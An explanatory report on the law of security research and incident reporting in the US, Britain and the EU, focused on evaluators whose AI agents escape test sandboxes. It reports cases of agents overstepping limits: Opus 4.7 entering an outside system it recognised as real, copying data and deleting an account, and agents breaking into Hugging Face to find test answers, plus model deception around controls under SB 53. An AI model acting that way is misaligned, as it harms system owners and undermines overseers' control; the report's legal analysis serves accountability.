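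Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, and its promise does not bind a prosecutor or a customer whose data the researcher saw. It asks researchers to tell nobody else about a flaw until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline for giving that permission, although it holds other maintainers to deadlines when its models find flaws in their software.

An agent could not easily use this route alone. Anyone who submits a report to Anthropic declares that they are the rightful author of the work, and software cannot make that declaration with legal effect. Anthropic also requires submitters to validate every vulnerability, and it may close false or theoretical reports written by AI. A person or company would have to submit the agent's finding and take responsibility for it.

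### The United States: a policy for prosecutors

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It carries both criminal and civil penalties (Kaufman & Canoles, *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*), so an intruder may be prosecuted, sued by the system's owner, or both. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), when it ruled that a police officer who looked up a record for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database.

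In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice directed prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). Under the policy's definition, which Legal News reprinted in full, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and the researcher must use the results mainly to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer.

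The department also decided not to prosecute most people who had only broken a contract, such as a website's terms of use (Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022)). That would help an evaluator whose cloud provider's terms forbid hacking tests, but it would not help much if the agent entered a stranger's system, because the evaluator had no permission to use that system at all.

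The policy protects researchers less than a law would. A defendant cannot use it as a defence, and it does not stop a company from suing, as legal experts warned in Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022). The department has since archived the announcement with a warning that it may be outdated. The policy itself is in the Justice Manual, the handbook for federal prosecutors, which the department can rewrite without Congress's approval.

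### Britain: no defence for good-faith research

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act has no exception for research in the public interest, so a researcher who knowingly enters a hospital's network without authorisation to prove that it is insecure commits the offence even if she tells the hospital within the hour.

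British governments have considered changing the Computer Misuse Act since 2021. RUSI, a British defence think tank, recounts that Patrick Vallance recommended a statutory defence in a 2023 review for the government. In January 2025, by then a minister, he rejected amendments on the subject because they could "inadvertently create a loophole". RUSI also cites research in which 60% of British security professionals called the Act a barrier to their work.

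The review was still under way in February 2026, when Jarvis (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, answered a parliamentary question on whether a defence would cover threat intelligence. A day later, the opposition proposed another review, to finish within a year of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becoming law (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

In May the government promised to include reform of the Computer Misuse Act in its National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point, but said the test would be whether the law gave researchers a clear and workable defence. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the safe harbour researchers had wanted.

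AI has given both sides of this debate a new argument. Malik, of the security company Rapid7, told Computer Weekly that defenders need a public-interest defence before they can use AI tools at the necessary scale, since attackers already use them freely. But a broad defence would also cover people who carelessly point an agent at a stranger's network. A possible compromise would protect only people who chose their targets themselves and could stop the agent at any time. The reform does not appear to have taken effect yet, so British researchers still depend on the owner's consent and the prosecutor's judgement.

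### Testing an AI and testing with an AI

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to give people who test their models a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account bans. Companies' terms of service forbade much of what safety researchers need to do, such as trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and some researchers feared being sued or losing their accounts. A researcher who loses their account cannot finish the study, even if nobody sues.

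In 2025 Longpre and a larger group called for companies to run broader disclosure programmes with legal protection. They also proposed the Disclosure Coordination Center.

Adoption of safe harbours for AI research has been uneven. HackerOne, the bug-bounty platform, records whether each company has adopted one, but Anthropic's entry was blank in May 2026. Anthropic may have declined, or nobody may have filled it in. Anthropic's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and directs people to a separate email address. Its legal promise covers research done under the bounty's rules, so people who study jailbreaks can't be sure it applies to them.

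Even if every developer adopted these proposals, they would not protect people whose AI finds flaws in other organisations' systems. Anthropic can promise not to sue a person who tests Claude, but if someone's copy of Claude gets into a bank's network, only the bank can give up its own claim. Anthropic says researchers are free to report similar flaws to other organisations, but that does not give them permission to test those organisations' systems.

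Authorisation and legal protection are much less of a problem when the owner consents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), reported that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories. The 18 departments involved had agreed to take part, so the people running the AI did not need a safe harbour.

### If an agent enters a stranger's system by mistake

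An evaluated agent that reaches an outside system has no such consent. The conditions that apply to human researchers still give a rough idea of its evaluator's legal risk.

| Condition | Agent crashes a library in the sandbox | Agent enters a stranger's system, notices and stops | Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's July review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised scope | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Good faith | Met | Probably met, if staff believed the test was sealed | Probably met by the staff; doubtful if the model's own reasoning counts |
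| Minimal intrusion | No intrusion | Probably met | Not met; the model copied data and deleted an account |
| Prompt report | Up to the evaluator | Up to the evaluator | Made within days of discovery, but only after a search of old runs |

The law treats people and companies, not software, as the finders of a vulnerability. An AI agent is not a legal person in the US or Britain, so it cannot claim safe harbour, sign a report or pay damages. When a contractor runs the test, it is less clear whether the contractor or the developer is the finder. Their contract should name one of them, because otherwise each may wait for the other to notify the system's owner.

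It is harder to say whose good faith counts. In Britain, a person commits the basic offence only if they knew the access was unauthorised. The US law requires intent, and under the 2022 policy prosecutors should charge unauthorised access only if the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised. Staff who honestly believed that a test was sealed lacked that knowledge, so a criminal case against them over the first few minutes of an intrusion looks weak. It would look much stronger if they had learned from an alert where the agent was and had let the run continue.

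A prosecutor might argue that the agent's knowledge should count too. Courts often hold a company responsible for what its employees know, and Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real. But an agent is not an employee, and no court seems to have applied the rule to software. If one did, an evaluator's own transcripts could become the best evidence against it, which would unfortunately give evaluators a reason to keep fewer of them.

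The US good-faith policy may help evaluators less than it seems to, because it protects people who access a computer solely to deal with a security flaw, and an evaluator wants to measure a model. An evaluator could argue that measuring hacking ability eventually makes everyone safer, but that argument seems weak when the agent was looking for a flag in a stranger's database. A better defence is probably that the staff made an honest mistake.

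Not knowing about the intrusion is a weaker defence against a negligence lawsuit, where the owner would need to show that the evaluator had been careless, not that it had known. Happe and colleagues contrast AI agents with older hacking tools, where the operator set the targets and someone could list the possible actions in advance. An agent chooses its own actions, and its choices can be hard to explain afterwards. Before July 2026, an evaluator might have argued that nobody could have foreseen an agent leaving its test. That argument would be hard to make after the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that summer.

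Only a system's owner, or someone acting for the owner, can authorise entry to it, so a contractor's scope document cannot authorise entry to a system that belongs to neither the contractor nor its client. Opus 4.7's guess that the company had an arrangement with the organisers would not have made its access lawful. A prompt that lists no targets does not permit access to every system.

The document matters more between the contractor and the developer, because their contract can make one of them pay for damage outside the agreed scope, although it cannot stop the victim from suing either. A company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, with exceptions for some unusually dangerous work. It is debatable whether a hacking test with the safeguards off is dangerous enough to qualify. The victim could also argue more simply that the developer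 was itself negligent in switching off the safeguards without checking that the sandbox was sealed.

Under either country's law, a person who had the necessary knowledge committed the offence when the access happened, and reporting it promptly does not undo it. But a prompt report is evidence of good faith, may persuade the owner not to sue, and lets the owner limit the damage, which also limits what the evaluator might have to pay. AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its agents' activity, according to Pinsent Masons.

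The report should also tell the owner what data the evaluator still has. An agent's transcript may contain the owner's files or customers' email addresses. Anthropic tells human researchers not to keep such data, but an evaluator that deletes it immediately may destroy evidence the owner needs. It would be better to restrict access to the records, describe them to the owner and ask what to do with them.

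An engineer whose employer has decided not to report a vulnerability may have the least protection. If she tells the maintainer anyway, she may breach her contract. Whistleblowing laws mostly cover crimes, danger or broken legal duties, so a bug in an image library might not qualify. In November a committee of British MPs listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). An engineer's safest course is to get permission, before the test begins, to report such findings.

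### When the maintainer must tell the authorities

Nothing above requires an evaluator to report an ordinary bug. The most important new reporting duty falls on the maintainer. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products, and any severe security incident affecting them. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a company that learns of either has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. For a vulnerability, its final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available, and for an incident it has a month.

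The reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team, and routine bugs need not be reported (TechTarget). Products that were already on sale are covered (Jones Day, 2026). According to Addleshaw Goddard, it makes no difference how the manufacturer learns of the exploitation. A customer complaint or a news story starts the 24-hour reporting period, and an email from an evaluator presumably would too. An evaluator that writes to a maintainer should therefore state whether its agent used the flaw against anyone outside the test.

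Suppose that a manufacturer learns on 6 October that an intruder has exploited a flaw in its product, and publishes a fix 21 days later, on 27 October. JFrog took the same time over its July advisory. The manufacturer's early warning is due on 7 October, its full notification on 9 October and its final report on 10 November. The authorities would know about the flaw for 20 days before users could install the fix.

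That is a long time to keep this kind of secret. An independent guide to the law, cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), points out that the reporting platform will hold a running list of Europe's most dangerous unfixed flaws, which attackers would be eager to read.

ScanDog's *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?* says the duty to report applies when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. An agent that crashes a library in its own sandbox clearly doesn't meet that standard, and the preamble to the law excludes flaws found through good-faith testing. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face were malicious actors. The agents had no permission, but they were looking for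 answers to a test, and the people running them meant no harm.

The duty to report severe incidents may apply anyway, since it depends more on what happened to the product than on who caused it. A manufacturer with 24 hours to decide would be wise to send the early warning and argue about the definition later. The law did not cover the July attacks because its reporting duties had not yet taken effect.

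The law covers companies that build a small open-source library into products they sell, but mostly not the volunteers who maintain it. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its own product must also tell whoever maintains the component. An AI company would then be legally required to tell the maintainer about some flaws its agents found, but only if it sold an affected product in the EU. It would have no such duty if it had used the library only as test material.

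### When the developer must tell the authorities

Laws about AI incidents require the developer to report them, but most concern much greater harm than a break-in. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. One could argue that a hacking test that goes wrong meets that description, but the case would be difficult to make.

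The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice under the Act adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is debatable whether these rules cover a model that had not been released when the incident happened. If an agent has read personal data, EU data-protection law may also require the organisation responsible for the data to notify a regulator. That organisation is usually the victim, and it can't meet the deadline until it learns of the intrusion.

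| Law | Who reports | Trigger | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of the product | Active exploitation or a severe incident | 24 hours |
| EU data-protection law | Organisation responsible for the data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developer of a very powerful model | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cyber breach under the code |
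| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developer | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Britain has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted as another of its ten gaps. AISI relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, and the committee warned that this does not guarantee they will disclose incidents.

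On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that is meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules and a consultation are to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause more broadly and objects to it. Smith argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect the developer wherever it was based.

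Narayan has also said that the government is considering how organisations could identify and report near misses. An agent finding a hole in its sandbox and not exploiting it would be a good example. None of the laws in the table clearly requires anyone to report such a finding, although reporting it could prevent the next break-in. A British rule on near misses could be the first to require this, provided that the agent had some way to tell the evaluator.
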